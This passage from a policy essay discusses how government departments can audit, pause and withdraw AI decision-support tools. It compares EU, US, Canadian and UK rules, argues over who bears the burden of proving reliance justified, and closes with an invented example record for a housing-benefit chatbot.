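Fifteen is a reasonable compromise for a tool whose errors do moderate harm. If a wrong output could lead to someone losing their home, the department might prefer 13 and accept a false alarm about every other year. None of these rules detects smaller changes well. If the error rate rose to 6 per cent, an alarm at 15 would go off in only 22 per cent of months. A running total with an alarm at 35 errors in three months' audits (600 outputs) would detect that rise about 60 per cent of the time and go off falsely about 2 per cent of the time.

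The baseline is uncertain too. If it came from a test in which the tool got 480 of 500 cases right, the true error rate could have been between about 3 and 6 per cent from the start. Several early alarms may therefore mean that the department overestimated the tool's accuracy, rather than that the tool has got worse.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any month that the error rate has doubled, and that otherwise it has stayed the same. About 69 per cent of alarms at 15 errors would then reflect a real increase rather than bad luck, which is enough to justify auditing another 200 outputs the same week.

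Auditing only the cases that people appeal would cost less but could miss a rise in errors. Suppose the tool's errors lead to 200 wrong decisions in January. Half deny people money they are owed, and half pay people too much. If a tenth of the people in the first group appeal and win, the department sees 10 successful appeals. In June there are 400 wrong decisions, but the extra 200 are all overpayments, which nobody appeals, so the department still sees 10. A new leaflet explaining how to appeal could also double the number of successful appeals even if the tool was no less accurate.

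Auditing only flagged outputs misleads in a similar way. In the earlier example, a simple test flagged a third of outputs as risky, and 20 per cent of those were wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If the error rate among the rest rose to 8 per cent, the overall rate would rise from 8 to 12 per cent, but an audit of flagged outputs would still find 20 per cent. Appeals and flags help officials find particular mistakes to fix, but measuring how common mistakes are requires a random sample of all outputs.

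### Pausing and withdrawing

The department should decide in advance what happens after an alarm. Staff can keep using a tool that drafts reminder letters while experts carry out the second audit. If the tool informs decisions to stop payments, staff should work without it until the results are in. An automatic pause also protects the manager who would otherwise have to justify the delay.

Whether to withdraw the tool permanently depends on how well staff would do without it. In the earlier cost example, staff working unaided got 5 per cent of decisions wrong. The tool was wrong 8 per cent of the time, but when staff caught 60 per cent of its mistakes, only 3.2 per cent of decisions were wrong. If staff have grown careless and catch only 20 per cent, the error rate rises to 6.4 per cent, and withdrawing the tool would reduce errors unless the department can restore the checks.

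Skill loss complicates this choice. If staff are out of practice and now get 7 per cent of unaided cases wrong, removing the tool would increase errors until their skills recover. The department might then withdraw the tool one office at a time, retraining staff as it goes. The risk of skill loss is another reason to keep measuring unaided work while the tool is in use.

### What current rules require

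Most of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

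The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt these practices. Canada's four-level directive on automated decisions binds federal departments. The table gives its requirements as they stood in 2023, before the June 2025 amendments. The UK government's AI Playbook dates from 2025 and is guidance. Yorke treated it as current in October 2026.

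| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | Canada's directive | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and testing | Relevant, representative data (Articles 10 and 26); tests against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Tests before use; an impact assessment that covers data quality; monitoring | Relevant, accurate, up-to-date data; bias tests before launch; scheduled monitoring | Objective measures, which each body chooses |
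| Human oversight | Trained staff who can notice faults and override the system (Articles 14 and 26) | Trained operators, human oversight and a route of appeal | A person makes the final decision at the upper two levels | Validation of high-risk decisions; meaningful intervention |
| Stopping use | The body using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that it presents a risk (Article 26) | The agency must stop uses that lack the minimum practices, unless it grants a waiver | Backup plans at the upper two levels | No binding duty |

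The EU AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from a deployer, which uses it. A public body can be both, for example if it builds a classifier on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that suspends a system must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It is responsible for the relevance of input data only to the extent that it controls the data. Article 27 also requires certain public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

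### What the rules leave open

A department could not use any of these rules to decide whether its chatbot's 96 per cent is good enough. Yorke examined 37 documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, and found that both groups expect testing and human oversight but leave most measures and pass marks to providers and public bodies. The EU Act requires a provider to set thresholds before testing, but the provider chooses them. Guidance from the UK's National Audit Office and other audit bodies recommends running the same prompt several times but doesn't specify how much disagreement between the answers is too much.

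Yorke also found differences that affect a decision to pause. The UK documents mention pausing in guidance, not in binding rules, and seldom specify what follows if a tool fails a check. A department may also know too little about its tool. The UK's template for public records about algorithms lets a body leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. Readers of a record with that blank could not tell if the model had changed. The EU Act, by contrast, requires a system's instructions to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

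The study covers what documents require, which may differ from what organisations do. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry, but did not report how far a second coder would have agreed. A reasonable argument for leaving thresholds open is that the people who run a service know best how much harm its errors do. A single national pass mark would be too strict for reminder letters or too lax for evictions. But this discretion is defensible only if the organisation has to justify the threshold it picked.

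In a stronger criticism of New York's courts, Williams argues that institutions use process, such as policies, training and review duties, to make up for missing evidence on AI tools' error rates. Since June 2026, the state's judges have been able to adopt a model rule requiring anyone who files a document to understand the limits of any AI tool they used and carefully review its output. Nobody can sensibly meet that duty without error rates for the particular tool and task, and the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Even when the court system's technology division approves a tool, that means only that it is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

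The work of checking AI output then falls on people with few resources to do it. The bar association's guidance has legal aid organisations track their own error rates. One judge improvised reliability experiments during a dispute. People who cannot afford a lawyer may have the same duty to review AI output as attorneys, but no training to do so.

One of the experiments Liu reanalysed shows why a record of training is weak evidence. A tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance on logic problems to judge it better, so a manager who measured only this skill would have called the tutorial a success. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people who had taken the tutorial improved no more than those who had not. The estimated effect on accuracy was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, with a range from a drop of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0.

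Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, where lawyers use software to find relevant documents in large collections. Courts have accepted it for over a decade because reviewers can label a sample and calculate how many of the relevant documents the software found. Williams thinks generated documents are hard to measure this way because each is unique. That seems too pessimistic for government. A department that summarises thousands of similar files a month can check a sample and count the summaries that leave out a disability, even though no two are alike. Williams also objects to private pilots because nobody records or shares the results, but a department can address this by publishing its methods and findings.

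### Who should have to prove that reliance is justified

An individual reviewer is poorly placed to prove that the chatbot is reliable, even though she knows the case and signs the decision. She sees too few errors to measure its reliability, and she did not choose it or set her own workload. If she cannot show that it is reliable, her only safe course is to redo its work. Williams calls leaving the proof to her a misallocation of responsibility, and the evidence on how poorly people catch errors supports that view.

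Green would require the agency to show, before adoption, that its proposed oversight works. The agency has the case files, can test its own staff and can give them more time if they miss too many errors. But it also wants its project to succeed, and it would be assessing its own work. A small council may have nobody who can design a test. Unless someone has the authority to reject the agency's evidence, Green's requirement could become a formality.

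Suppliers can test a model once on behalf of hundreds of agencies, and they know when it is about to change. That is a good reason for the EU to put substantial testing duties on providers. However, a supplier does not know how its model will behave with a particular department's guidance and staff, and it has an interest in selling the model. Experts who gave evidence in New York warned courts not to take vendors' claims at face value. The EU Act also lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

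An outside auditor has less reason to want a particular answer but depends on what others disclose. During the Robodebt investigation, for example, an official misled the Ombudsman. Williams cites research that found auditors need more than a model's outputs for a rigorous audit.

It seems best to ask each party for the evidence it can produce. The supplier should disclose the model version and its known faults and give notice of changes. The agency should test the tool and the staff on its own cases. An auditor should be able to see the raw results and repeat a sample of the judgements. The reviewer should have to carry out only the checks that the agency has shown to work. When evidence is missing, the overall burden should fall on the agency, because only the agency can decide not to use the tool. If a decision could lead to someone losing their home, the agency should not use the tool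 without that evidence. For reminder letters, a small test and a monthly audit would be enough, since a long wait for proof would do more harm than the errors.

### A record of the decision to rely

Yorke proposes a short record of what a tool is for, which version the organisation tested, which cases it left out, what it found, who is responsible, what would trigger further action and which properties nobody has tested. Yorke has not tested the proposal, so it is unclear whether such records lead to better decisions. They would at least let an auditor or a claimant's lawyer see what the department knew. The example below adds a test of the staff and an end date. The tool and all the figures are invented, and the costs use the method and staff-time figures from the earlier cost example.

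| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | HomeCheck, a chatbot that answers staff questions about changes of household; model version of 12 January 2027 |
| Decision it informs | Whether a housing payment continues, changes or stops |
| Excluded uses | Joint tenancies, suspected fraud, and replies sent directly to claimants |
| Harm of a wrong decision | About 1,000 on average; a few people could lose their homes |
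| Data | Current housing guidance with start and end dates; no outdated rule in 300 sampled passages, so up to about 1% could be outdated |
| Test of the tool | 480 of 500 past cases right (96%; range 94% to 97%) |
| Weakest group | Irregular earnings: 188 of 200 right (94%; range 90% to 97%) |
| Test of staff | Caught 24 of 40 planted errors (60%; range 45% to 74%); accepted 190 of 200 right answers |
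| Reason for relying | Expected cost per case: 28 with a check, 40 without one, 85 unaided |
| Required check | Open the linked paragraph and confirm that it is in force and covers this claimant; three minutes allowed |
| Not tested | Reliance after six months of use; the annual change in benefit rates |
| Monitoring | Experts judge 200 random outputs a month, with an alarm at 15 errors; 10 planted errors a month |
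| Reasons to pause | An alarm, a new model version, or a rule change that is not yet in the guidance; any office manager may pause use at once |
| Fallback | The written procedure from before the chatbot; each caseworker decides ten claims a month without it |
| Responsibility | The director of housing benefits accepts the risk; the head of quality assurance runs the tests; the supplier gives 60 days' notice of changes; an outside auditor repeats 50 judgements a year |
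| Claimant's remedy | A fresh decision by an official who has not seen the chatbot's answer |
| Decision | Use in 12 offices from 1 March 2027; use ends on 31 August 2027 unless the director signs a new record |
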